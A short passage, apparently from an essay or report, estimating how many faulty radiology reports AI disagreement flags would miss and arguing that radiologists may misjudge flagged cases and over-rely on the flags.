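If the flags caught 60% of the 12 faulty reports, they would still miss about 5. That rate is optimistic, since it is close to the better result from the two versions of Paul and colleagues' dermatology check. At the other version's 37%, the flags would miss 7 or 8. Errors that several agents share would be the hardest to flag.

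A flag also only shows the radiologist where to look. In the melanoma experiment, the doctors knew where they and the AI disagreed and still resolved nearly half of the disagreements wrongly. If radiologists recognised half of the flagged errors, they would correct 3 or 4 of the 12 errors. About 5 of the 84 unflagged reports would still be wrong, and a radiologist who had come to rely on the flags would have little reason to examine unflagged reports closely.
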